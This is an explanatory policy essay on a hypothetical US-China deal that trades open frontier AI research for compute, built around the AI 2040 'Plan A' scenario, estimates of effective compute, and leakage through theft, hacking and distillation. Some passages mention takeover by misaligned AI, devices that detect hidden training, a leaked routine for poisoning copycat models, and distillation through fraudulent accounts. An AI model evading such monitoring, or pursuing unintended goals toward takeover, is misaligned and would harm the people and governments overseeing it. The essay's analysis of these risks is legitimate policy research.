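# Trading open AI research for computing power: how a US-China bargain could work

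## What would be exchanged, and who holds it

The United States and China compete with each other and build most of the world's leading AI systems. American companies are ahead in both main ingredients, the specialised chips that train and run AI models and the unpublished know-how for using those chips well. Some writers on AI policy would like the two governments to bargain over these ingredients instead of racing. Frontier research, meaning work on the most capable systems, would become visible to the other country or to the public, and the two sides would agree on how many advanced chips each may have. The fullest published proposal for such openness is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a long scenario from July 2026 that is usually called Plan A, after the policy it recommends.

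### The assets

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train, test and run AI models. It comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. Analysts measure it in gigawatts, by how much power the data centres can draw, or in "H100 equivalents", by comparison with the H100, a widely used chip from the American company Nvidia.

Algorithmic secrets are unpublished knowledge of how to build and train better models: architectures, training recipes, methods for preparing data, and the results of experiments, including failed ones. A company that uses this knowledge to train the same model on half the chips has effectively doubled its chips. The term "effective compute" describes this combined capacity, calculated as compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it.

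Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has them can run the model, even if they know little about how it was made, so publishing weights is different from publishing research. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, while the makers of a closed model keep the weights private and let customers send it questions. A rival can still train another model on the answers, a technique called distillation, and so gain some of the original's abilities.

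Export controls are US and allied rules that limit sales to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them. They are what an American president can most easily offer, because changing a licensing rule is much easier than making companies open their research. Private companies own the research and most of the chips. According to Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*, opening the research would mean "strong-arming" them into wiping out enormously valuable intellectual property.

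### Who is ahead in late 2026

The US has a large lead in computing power, however it is measured. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's share of the world's AI compute at about 11 percent in gigawatts but only about 5 percent in H100 equivalents, because Chinese chips do less computing with the same electricity. These figures imply that Chinese data centres get roughly 40 percent as much computing from each watt as data centres elsewhere. According to the Carnegie Endowment, almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were in the US in May 2025. The research group Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Europe 2031 expects China's share in gigawatts to reach around 15 percent by 2031, when the US would have slightly less than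 70 percent.

Nobody can count secrets in the same way, and judgements differ on how far behind China is. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a mostly sympathetic critique of the plan, puts China well behind in its ability to push the algorithmic frontier. But Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, from November 2025, argued that most advances by one country quickly spread to the other, or that the other steals them. Both can be true, because China may be far behind in making discoveries but only slightly behind in having them. For a deal that sells discoveries, the gap in having them is the one that matters.

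The leading American companies keep the weights of their strongest models private, so the Chinese cannot download them. Americans, however, can already download good Chinese models, because Chinese developers such as DeepSeek publish the weights of many of theirs.

The US and its allies hold the export controls, though their policy has not been entirely steady. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper by an AI company that wants America to stay ahead, described limits on China's chip supply as still in force in May, whereas Forethought points out that Nvidia lobbied successfully to have controls on its chips removed. China is building its own supply chain. In testimony to a House committee in April, Chan (2026) described a "full-stack" approach that runs from chips to applications. Chan added that Chinese policymakers are aiming for a practical technology to speed up many industries, rather than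 artificial general intelligence, AI that can do more or less any intellectual task. If so, Beijing may value American frontier research less than Americans suppose, and may put more value on chips that can run ordinary AI services.

### Two forms of the exchange

A deal could combine these assets in two ways. In one, the US opens its research and China accepts a lasting American lead in compute. China gets knowledge it would otherwise have to discover, copy or steal, and the contest over chips ends with the US ahead. In the other, the US lets China have more chips, and China opens its research and data centres to checks. China gets the chips, which are its greatest shortage, and the US can see what Chinese developers are doing. Both include a compute concession, meaning any term that changes or fixes a country's access to compute, whether a sale, a cap or an accepted ratio.

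Research and chips are awkward to trade for each other because they differ so much once they change hands. The US could still use its algorithms after publishing them and would lose only its exclusive access, but it could never take them back. Europe 2031 notes that the chip supply chain already runs at close to full capacity wherever the chips end up, so an extra shipment to China probably means fewer chips for somebody else. Computing power can be withheld later, though, because a seller can stop the next shipment and the owner of a data centre can switch it off.

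The exchange is also politically difficult. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the concessions that would make a deal attractive to China, access to algorithms and time to catch up, are also the ones Washington is most likely to refuse. Beijing, in turn, would see a deal that preserved a decisive American advantage as containment. Friedman is criticizing Plan A, but the objection also applies to either pure form of the exchange, because each asks one side to accept a single large loss.

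A mix of research and chips spreads the loss around, and it is possible because both can be divided. Governments can open some kinds of research and not others, and they can license chips by type, number and year. Effective compute is the amount of compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, so a little more of one can substitute for a little more of the other. Suppose, for illustration, that the US has ten times China's compute and algorithms three times as efficient, a lead of 30 to 1. Publishing every algorithm would cut the lead to 10 to 1, as would publishing nothing and letting China's compute triple. A halfway deal would do the same if the US shared enough to cut the efficiency gap from 3 to 1.5 and China's compute grew by half. Real algorithms are harder to trade off against compute, since some work well only on very large clusters, but three quite different treaties can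 still leave about the same gap between the two countries.

A proposal published by LawAI goes further and merges the assets. Both governments would fund a joint US-Chinese laboratory, "OpenSeek", which would start from one base model and produce two versions, one for each country's political context and values. The two countries would then divide the compute for inference, the running of finished models, roughly equally. This would both share the research and set a compute ratio, but it would require a degree of trust that neither government has shown.

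### *AI 2040: Plan A*

The AI Futures Project is an American nonprofit that became famous for *AI 2027*, a 2025 forecast that ended in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. Plan A is its account of what should happen instead. Its six authors are Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo. Larsen led the work, according to *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a close reading of the scenario and its supplements. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, is the organisation's executive director.

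The authors call the plan "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction". They recommend that governments adopt it, then describe what they would expect to happen next. They chose to write a story because, in their view, most AI policy proposals fail when someone tries to describe in detail a plausible world in which they succeed. Friedman replies that a story cannot stress-test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy depends on. This seems fair about the decision to sign, but it has less force against the later chapters, where the authors have to say how inspectors would find the chips.

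In the story, AI companies would fully automate AI research in 2030 if nobody intervened. In 2029 an American president proposes a joint slowdown and China agrees. The Chinese leadership has its own worries about job losses and runaway AI, and fears what the US might do if it reached superintelligence (AI better than the best humans at everything) first. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that China is also losing the race, so an "enforced tie" would suit it. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, contributed some of the plan's text.

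The arrangements in the first year are crude. The big owners of data centres and their suppliers publicly declare their major purchases and sales, and each country sends inspectors to the other. All new training runs stop. Existing models keep running on machines that both sides fit with devices to detect new training. By the end of the year, each government is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1 percent of AI compute, and most of the world has joined a group called the Consortium.

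In 2030 the Consortium adopts four principles. The first is to buy time by slowing down whenever confidence in safety requires it. The second is total research transparency, which means publishing nearly all frontier AI research. Planned Obsolescence says that, roughly speaking, everyone can see whatever any AI researcher can see and run any experiment that any researcher can run. Model weights stay secured, even from researchers, as do customers' data and a small amount of other sensitive material. The third principle is to spread AI widely, so that dozens of companies in many countries reach the frontier. The fourth is to keep progress reversible. The Consortium steers developers towards larger training runs rather than better algorithms, because governments can shut down a data centre but can't make people forget an algorithm. Capabilities then rise under supervision until 2035, pause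 at about the level of top human experts, and resume rising towards superintelligence in 2040.

Kokotajlo now regrets the order of events in the plot. In August he told Lawfare that serious domestic regulation should probably come before the agreement with China, because working regulation in the US would make the agreement easier to get.

In their summary of a late July podcast interview with Kokotajlo, Rodriguez and Cox (2026) report that the authors see a 5 to 20 percent chance of Plan A or something like it happening. Hamamoto found a lower range, 3 to 15 percent, in a supplement that compares the possible plans and collects five authors' estimates. "Something like it" is a looser target, which may explain part of the difference. Kokotajlo had also changed his estimate by the time of the Lawfare interview, where he was encouraged by a petition from about 1,000 AI company employees in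 favour of letting governments slow development. On either range, the authors think their plan will probably not happen. They put the chance of a race at nearly full speed at 25 to 50 percent. Friedman reports that, by their own analysis, an agreement once made has roughly a 48 percent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years.

They recommend it anyway because they think the alternatives are worse. Lifland estimates a 72 percent chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend) if the US attempts Plan A, and a 25 percent chance if it races, though he is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers.

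### What Plan A does with the chips

In the scenario, Forethought puts the split of computing power before the deal at 80 percent for the US, 8 percent for China and 12 percent for everyone else. By 2040 it is 35, 20 and 45. America's lead over China shrinks from ten to one to less than two to one, and the rest of the world gains the most. China's 8 percent before the deal looks low beside the 15 percent that Europe 2031 forecasts for about the same date, but Europe 2031 measures gigawatts. At today's efficiency gap, 15 percent of the power would be about 7 percent of the computing, so the choice of unit could account for most of the difference.

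These are shares of a fast-growing total, however. On Forethought's reading of the plan's compute supplement, the world's total compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, so a US with 35 percent would still own several thousand times what it started with. An American negotiator who cares about prosperity could happily accept that, but one who cares about relative power would want something in return, if they accepted it at all.

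That something is hard to find in chips. Neither the 2029 negotiation nor the four principles set a rate for exchanging openness for compute. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that the third principle "is achieved by the first two", because other countries catch up on their own if everyone publishes and nobody races. China's gains are therefore a by-product of the design and are not given in return for anything in particular. The caps on production have the same gap. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a broadly favourable review, quotes an American limit of 5 billion H100 equivalents and 80 million robots in 2032. It finds no natural rule for dividing such limits between the two countries and expects the worst disagreement to be over robots.

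Plan A is an odd mixture of the two forms of exchange, because the US gives ground on both research and compute. According to Planned Obsolescence, publishing would surrender a large part of America's lead, and its compute advantage would probably shrink too. In return, the US would get a slowdown, a view of Chinese research and inspectors in Chinese data centres. That is plenty for someone who thinks the race is likely to end in catastrophe. Forethought more or less agrees, judging that the plan reduces the risk of AI takeover by much more than it raises the chance of Chinese dominance, but would still like versions that better preserve the present balance between the two countries.

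### What a negotiator would have to settle

To design such a version, a negotiator would need the missing estimate of what algorithmic secrets are worth in compute, such as how many chips would make up for the loss of a year's lead in research. The negotiator would then have to subtract the value of whatever China obtains anyway through spying, departing staff and distillation. The next step would be to decide how much research to open, to whom, and which chips or caps to concede.

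Each side will compare the offer with its outside option, which is what it expects to get without a deal. The deals that both sides prefer to their outside options make up the bargaining range, which may be empty. Even a deal within that range can run into a commitment problem, where the terms suit both countries now but one would later gain by breaking them. Whether a deal holds therefore depends heavily on the order in which the two sides hand things over, on what either can take back, and on verification, which is how each checks on the other without having to trust it. A negotiator would also need the consent of the companies that own the research, of Congress and of the Chinese leadership, and should know beforehand which smaller agreements would be worth having if any of them refused.

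## How to value algorithmic secrets against computing power

A negotiator who wants to value research in terms of chips needs a common unit. The usual choice is effective compute, which is compute (C) multiplied by algorithmic efficiency (A). *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "compute-equivalent gain" for the factor by which a new method reduces the compute needed to train an equally good model. If the old method needs three units of compute and the new one needs one, the gain is 3.

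Nobody can observe A directly, so researchers usually calculate it as a residual. They measure how much models have improved, subtract the improvement that extra training compute alone would have produced, and attribute the rest to algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to the way economists estimate productivity. Both methods have the same weakness, because the residual includes the effects of anything nobody measured. Better data and better staff therefore count as "algorithms", even though a company can't transfer its staff by publishing research.

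### A worked example

Suppose that the US has 10 units of compute and China has 2, that algorithmic efficiency triples every year, and that Chinese models are seven months behind American ones. Suppose also that secrets explain the whole lag, so Chinese developers now use the methods American developers used seven months ago. In seven months, efficiency grows by a factor of 3^(7/12), or about 1.9. Full disclosure would therefore multiply China's effective compute by 1.9, from 2 units to 3.8.

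Before disclosure, the US leads China in effective compute by 9.5 to 1 (10 × 1.9 against 2). Disclosure cuts that lead to 5 to 1 (10 × 1.9 against 2 × 1.9). The US could reach the same ratio by keeping its secrets and letting China have another 1.8 units of chips, so the research is worth 1.8 units.

If secrets explain only half of the lag, disclosure moves China forward by three and a half months. The factor falls to 3^(3.5/12), about 1.4, and China would have the equivalent of 2.8 units. In general, the factor is g^(m/12), where g is the yearly gain in efficiency and m is the months of lag that come from secrets.

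Because this factor multiplies the chips China already has, the same research is worth twice as much to China if it has 4 units of computing power as it is if China has 2. An American negotiator who concedes chips therefore also raises the value of any research in the package, and should ask for more in return.

### Shares of compute

The best current figures on the distribution of AI compute come from customs records. These are useful because almost all advanced AI chips go through Taiwan for packaging, as 何 (2026) explains in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a news report on the figures. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that about 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the US and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself. The US took 78 percent of new compute in the first half of 2026, so its lead is growing. China has about 18 percent of the world's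 AI chips by number, but many of them are weaker models.

Other methods give China a smaller share. Epoch AI counted purchases of the leading chips and found that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. That count leaves out smuggled chips, which Epoch AI separately estimates at 290,000 to 1.6 million H100 equivalents through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total and would raise its share from 5 percent to roughly 7.5 percent. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, which is another reason to think the lowest figures are too low.

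Older estimates deserve less weight because they counted only known data centres. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covered only 10 to 20 percent of world capacity, and the Federal Reserve (2026) advises treating the Chinese figures in such data as lower bounds.

Epoch AI's customs figures imply an American lead in computing power of about seven to one. Dan Wang gives the same ratio in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, and *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) uses nine to one. By these estimates, the illustration's ratio of five to one understates the American lead.

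The world's stock of AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. Epoch AI also tracks the computing power of the chips sold each quarter, which has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The stock figure includes a surge in 2023, so the 2.5-fold rate is probably the better guide to the next year or two.

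At that pace, a one-off shipment of compute soon loses value. If China's own stock grew 2.5-fold in a year, a shipment equal to 90 percent of its present compute would equal only 36 percent of its stock by the end of that year. A one-off disclosure would also lose value, because American labs would keep making discoveries and a new gap would open. The values calculated above are therefore for continuing openness, like that in Plan A, and a single handover of documents would be worth much less.

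### The lag in months

Epoch AI measures the lag with its Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. From 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14. More recent estimates are similar. Wang puts the lag at six to nine months, and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts it at up to nine. In May the American government's AI testing centre, CAISI, estimated about eight. A commenter in a forum thread on that result, *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind*, objected that only the US government could run some of the tests, and suspected that a Chinese-led evaluation might have reached the opposite result.

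These month counts are less certain than they look. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, many of which are Chinese, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or eight points on the index. But Epoch AI also reports that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate eight points is about seven months. This is partly because scores rise in jumps, when companies release new models. An analyst can count from the frontier model just above the trailing model's score, from the one just below it, or from a smooth line through all the frontier models. scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers the smooth line because the other two methods overestimate or underestimate the time.

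Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the difference in test scores between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent, according to Caixin Global (2026). That gap is small, but a couple of points can take months to gain.

### The yearly gain in efficiency

Estimates of algorithmic progress are fewer and older. In 2024, Ho and colleagues analysed hundreds of past language models and found that training had become about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They put the rate at 2.8-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues tested individual innovations and extrapolated their effects to larger models. They could account for a 3,360-fold gain over the same period, or 2.1-fold a year. They think the remaining factor of 6.5 could come from better data, improvements they did not test, or errors in their extrapolation. They also cite Whitfill's argument that the 22,000-fold estimate may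 be about ten times too large, because models with better algorithms also tended to have more compute.

Both estimates end in 2023 and cover only pretraining, the first and traditionally largest phase of training. They leave out the reasoning models that followed, which work through a problem at length before answering. Ho and Berg estimated in 2025 that the shift to reasoning was equivalent to a tenfold gain in pretraining compute. The present rate could therefore be well above the factor of three used in the illustration.

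### The example with sourced figures

The table shows how many times larger China's effective compute would become under full disclosure. The last row covers a hypothetical year as unusual as the one that brought reasoning models.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | 3.5 months of lag from secrets | 7 months | 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 (Gundlach and colleagues) | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 2.8 (Ho and colleagues) | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
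| 3 (the illustration) | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| 10 (hypothetical) | 2.0 | 3.8 | 5.6 |

With the two published rates and a seven-month lag, full disclosure would make China's 10 percent of world compute as useful as 15 to 18 percent if secrets explain the whole lag, and 12 to 14 percent if they explain half. Stanford HAI (2026) put the world total at 17.1 million H100 equivalents, so China's share is about 1.7 million. Full disclosure would be worth between 0.4 million and 1.4 million H100 equivalents to China. Epoch AI's median estimate for all chips smuggled into the country through 2025 falls within that range.

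The upper end is hard to believe, because much of the lag must come from having fewer chips. Seven months ago a leading American lab had older methods and fewer chips, roughly half as many as it has now if its compute grew as fast as the world's stock. According to Parrack, a leading US lab has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, so the Chinese lab has only 29 percent of the American lab's current compute. If it matches the American model of seven months ago, its methods must be about 1.7 times as efficient as the American methods of that time. At the faster of the two published rates, American methods have since become about 1.8 times as efficient, which would put them only about 5 percent ahead of the Chinese methods. At the slower rate, the Chinese methods would be ahead.

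This calculation probably understates the value of the secrets. American labs have more customers to serve, so their advantage in training compute may be smaller than 3.5 to 1. Chinese labs also borrow American progress through distillation without learning how the Americans made it, and American labs may hold back their best models for a while. Halving the lag is a crude way to allow for these factors, but 1.2 to 1.4 looks like a more sensible starting point for a negotiator than 1.8.

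### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats algorithms as a fixed stock, although labs use chips to discover new ones. Parrack estimates that a 3.5-fold advantage in compute makes research about 1.9 times as fast. The speedup is smaller than the compute advantage because researchers can't split their work perfectly into parallel experiments. A country that gives up chips therefore loses some future discoveries, unless the other side has to publish what it finds.

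Chips also run finished models, and disclosing algorithmic secrets would make much less difference there. Parrack argues that America's real advantage is its multi-year lead in compute rather than its few months' lead in research. With equally good models and nine times China's compute, the US could run about nine times as many AI workers. If China spent half of its compute on research and the US spent the same amount, the US would have about 17 times as much compute as China left for everything else.

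Some published methods would increase the need for chips. Reasoning models get more out of a given amount of training, but they use more compute to answer each question. A country without enough chips to serve its users can't take full advantage of such methods. China's shortage is less severe than its share of the world's computing power suggests, though, because Chinese models can run abroad. Data centres elsewhere already use American-made chips to serve these models to customers (Bresnick 2026, *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*). According to Epoch AI, current US rules also generally allow Chinese companies to rent computing power abroad.

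Data is a bigger problem, because most estimates count it as algorithmic progress but it may not be part of the deal. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model, matched xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters because its makers pruned, deduplicated and curated their data. If the US publishes a method for cleaning data but keeps the data, China gets part of the benefit and has to do the cleaning itself. Plan A would keep customers' data private, so the estimates above cover somewhat more than it would disclose.

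Other advantages can't be transferred by sharing documents. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) observes that some innovations are specific to one firm's combination of models, hardware and supporting software. A Chinese lab with Huawei chips might have to redo much of the work. The value of skilled researchers is also hard to separate from the value of chips. Wang notes that researchers move from China to American labs partly because they can use much more compute there. More chips in China might keep some of them at home, and the formula would count the resulting gain in algorithms as a gain in hardware.

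National totals can also mislead, because a frontier model comes from one project. *Why America Wins*, an older essay from the AI Futures Project, put Google's share of the world's advanced compute at about 15 percent, OpenAI's at 5 to 10 percent, and DeepSeek's at barely 1 percent. Epoch AI judged in May that most AI compute probably does not go to the frontier labs. If Beijing pooled its chips in one project, it could catch up or even lead at the frontier without importing more chips, and American methods would immediately become more valuable to it.

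### Methods that pay off only at scale

Gundlach and colleagues tested whether a good method multiplies everyone's compute by the same factor, as the arithmetic so far has assumed. The assumption seems to fail for the advances that mattered most.

Researchers changed the components of a small Transformer, the design behind today's language models, one at a time and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same performance. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. All the improvements together, including the switch from an older design called the LSTM, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9, although multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7. Because innovations overlap, a negotiator who valued secrets one by one and multiplied the gains would overestimate their combined value.

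The researchers then trained and compared Transformers and LSTMs of different sizes. The Transformer's advantage grew with compute, from 7.9-fold at an easy performance target to 29-fold at a harder one. Extrapolating to the training budgets of 2023, they estimated a 352-fold advantage. A better rule for dividing compute between model size and data added another 3.7-fold gain at that scale. These two innovations account for 88 percent of the progress the researchers could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale. At small budgets, algorithms may have improved only about 20-fold in a decade, less than the 32-fold improvement they attribute to hardware.

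If this pattern holds for present secrets, they are worth less to the side that is short of chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives an extreme version, in which capability equals compute multiplied by either compute or the rating of the methods, whichever is smaller. Suppose China has 2 units of compute and methods rated 5, while American methods are rated 10. China's capability is 2 × 2, or 4, and American methods alone would not change that. Five more units of compute alone would raise it to 7 × 5, or 35. With both, it would be 7 × 7, or 49. The compute alone adds 31, and the two together add 45.

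Reality is much less extreme. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the Transformer's advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63 percent a year for models whose compute roughly quadruples each year. At that rate, a developer with a seventh of America's compute would get about half of America's gain from an innovation as large as the Transformer. The developer would lose less on smaller innovations, since most of those in the study helped models of every size about equally.

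However, results from large American training runs, including the failures, may be worth more to China than to a country with plenty of compute. Methods that depend on scale can look unimpressive in small experiments, as Gundlach and colleagues point out, so a lab with few chips may discard a good one. The American results would show the lab which ideas to keep, without experiments that need more compute than it has.

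The evidence for scale dependence is also fairly thin. The largest models in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the 352-fold figure extrapolates from them to training runs many thousands of times larger. The figure is sensitive to small errors in estimating how LSTMs scale, and LSTMs might do better with enough tuning. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests another explanation for the pattern. Researchers may have found methods suited to large computers because they had large computers, and researchers with fewer chips might have found different methods. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes something like this, in which constraints on the industry helped push Chinese developers towards other kinds of progress.

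### Efficient Chinese models

Chinese developers have built strong models with relatively little computing power. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1, released in January 2025, with 4 × 10^24 operations. Grok 3 came out a month later with almost 90 times as much training compute and scored about the same on the index. The difference in compute may be due more to xAI's inefficiency than to DeepSeek's skill, but Alibaba's Qwen3 model of July 2025 also compared well with an American model. It used almost the same amount of compute as OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, released that August, and scored 145 to OpenAI's 140. The margins of error overlap slightly, and OpenAI may have kept its best methods for its closed models. *China has subverted the AI race* (Cain, 2026) reports that independent evaluators ranked Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 third on a leading capability index when it came out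 in July 2026, behind two American systems.

These results are evidence against the strong version of scale dependence, because they show that good methods can be useful even at a small fraction of the largest American training budgets. But they do not make American secrets more valuable to China. Either Chinese labs already have methods about as good as the American ones, or distillation gives them much of the benefit without the methods. In both cases, Beijing would have little reason to offer much for research alone and would probably ask for chips first.

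## How much already leaks through spying, staff and model outputs

How much Beijing would give up for American research depends partly on how much of it Chinese developers already get without a deal. Information leaves American labs when employees steal it, hackers break in, staff change jobs or talk to friends, companies publish papers or weights, and rivals train on a model's answers. What leaks varies by channel. For example, a million answers from an American model can teach a Chinese model to write better code, but they tell its developers little about how the Americans trained theirs. One criminal conviction is well documented, but most of the other evidence consists of accusations by companies and governments with a stake in the matter.

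### Theft by insiders

A San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. During that time he discussed a job as chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and then began setting up another. He told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by adapting Google's technology. He moved the files to his own computer in December 2023, shortly before he resigned.

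In August the trial judge overturned half of that verdict, the espionage counts, because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The theft counts stand. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*) and in September sentenced Ding to a year in prison less one day, with nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026). Ding is appealing. In October the US sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, 2026).

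The Ding case is the best-documented theft of American AI secrets, but it is weaker evidence of leakage than it first appears. The Wire China reports that prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had forwarded the secrets to anybody. The files were also mostly about hardware: Google's own AI chips, its network cards, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. They would have helped a company that could make or buy similar chips get more out of its compute, but they did not explain how to train better models. The oldest files had been in his cloud account for 19 months when he took them home.

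However, one disorganised engineer copied confidential files for about a year. A more careful thief could take anything an employee can open, including code, experimental results and perhaps weights.

Such a thief would still miss a lot. Andrew Lohn, who studies AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, made this point in testimony to a congressional commission in April (Lohn 2026, *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*). He gives the example of the machines that print the most advanced chips. They are hard to build even from stolen designs, and keeping one running takes decades of experience that exists mainly in engineers' heads. But Lohn expects this protection to weaken, because companies are writing down how they work so that AI agents can do more of it, and a thief can copy those documents.

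### Hacking

Chinese hackers have long targeted American companies. Lohn traces this history from the Titan Rain attacks on government and defence contractors more than 20 years ago to Operation Aurora in 2009, which took intellectual property from technology giants. In 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that their countries would not hack for commercial gain. Lohn remembers optimism then that China might comply, but he hears less of it today.

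A hack that stole a closed model's weights could be the most valuable leak. The thief would have the model's full abilities at once, but would need enough chips to run it and would still not know how to train its successor. Lohn cites no case of Chinese hackers taking a frontier lab's weights. He says China is actively recruiting experts, smuggling chips and training on the outputs of American models, but he describes theft of weights only as something China may want. The lack of public cases is only mildly reassuring, since a victim may not notice a good hack or may prefer not to announce it.

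Lohn thinks China's motive to steal models is growing. When he testified, Mythos, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding software flaws, was not open to the public, so China could learn its capabilities only by stealing it. If he is right, labs that hold back their best models to protect them also make them more attractive to steal.

China also accuses the United States of hacking. In October 2025 its Ministry of State Security said the US National Security Agency (NSA) had hacked the centre that keeps China's official time. The accusation didn't involve AI secrets, but Chinese negotiators would certainly bring it up if the Americans raised Chinese hacking.

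### Staff, conversation and publication

Staff who move take knowledge that documents leave out, such as which promising ideas failed and how to rescue a training run that is going wrong. They can't memorise a model's weights, and their knowledge starts to go out of date once they leave. Lohn says that China has drawn AI researchers home through coercion and incentives, such as the Thousand Talents recruitment programme, and that American policies that repelled foreign researchers helped it do so. He doesn't estimate how many secrets went with them, and a good estimate seems hard to make. He also notes that the US has a good record of keeping the foreign researchers it attracts, so this movement may well benefit America on balance.

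Conversation spreads ideas faster, but without the code or the months of tuning behind them. Published papers give more detail, and anyone can read them. Even a product launch reveals that an approach works, which is valuable because a lab with few chips can then commit them to it. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024 without explaining how it had trained it, and four months later DeepSeek released R1 and published a method.

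Companies also sometimes release information by accident. The source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, leaked in the spring of 2026. According to Lohn, the code included a routine that Anthropic used to poison models built to copy the product.

### Distillation

In distillation, a lab can train its own model to imitate a stronger model's answers. It can also have the stronger model grade the work of the lab's model, or ask it for the reasoning behind a finished answer and train on that. All of these transfer abilities, but not the weights or the methods that produced them.

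Labs routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is over distilling someone else's model without permission. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI, and about 150,000, or 1 percent, to DeepSeek, the most famous of the three.

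In June Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges to operators affiliated with Alibaba, and in September it raised the figure to more than 151 million between May and July, as The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* reports. The second count is about nine times the February total for all three labs. The two Alibaba counts cover overlapping periods, so they should not be added together. Some of the growth may come from better detection.

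Anthropic's evidence is mostly about who sent the questions. Anthropic matched internet addresses, payment methods and other data attached to the requests, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own systems. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers, and details of the Moonshot traffic matched the public profiles of senior staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. Copying model outputs is faster than any other channel except open publication. When Anthropic launched a new model during the MiniMax campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

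The American government has backed the companies. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an advisory published in September, the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, accuse six Chinese companies of distillation and say the Chinese government probably knew. They call distillation the core of the companies' development strategy rather than a supplement. But they infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which are evidence of effort more than of results. Some of the details are also doubtful. The advisory says DeepSeek was distilling Claude Sonnet 4.5 by mid-2025, but Anthropic only released that model in September 2025. Its list for Moonshot includes one of OpenAI's open-weight models, which anyone may download.

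Anthropic says a "significant part" of the Chinese labs' progress came from distillation. It supports export controls, and argues that Chinese successes only appear to show that the controls have failed. SCSP, an American think tank that shares the companies' concern, is more careful. Its October report, *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, labels the counts as allegations by the companies and points out that benchmark scores can't separate China's own engineering gains from gains due to distillation.

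As a rough estimate, if each of the 151 million exchanges produced 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), the total would be about 150 billion tokens. Developers typically pretrain a frontier model on more than 10 trillion, so distilled answers can't have replaced pretraining. But they could have supplied much of the later training, in which a model learns to reason, write code and use tools. Anthropic says the campaigns targeted those abilities.

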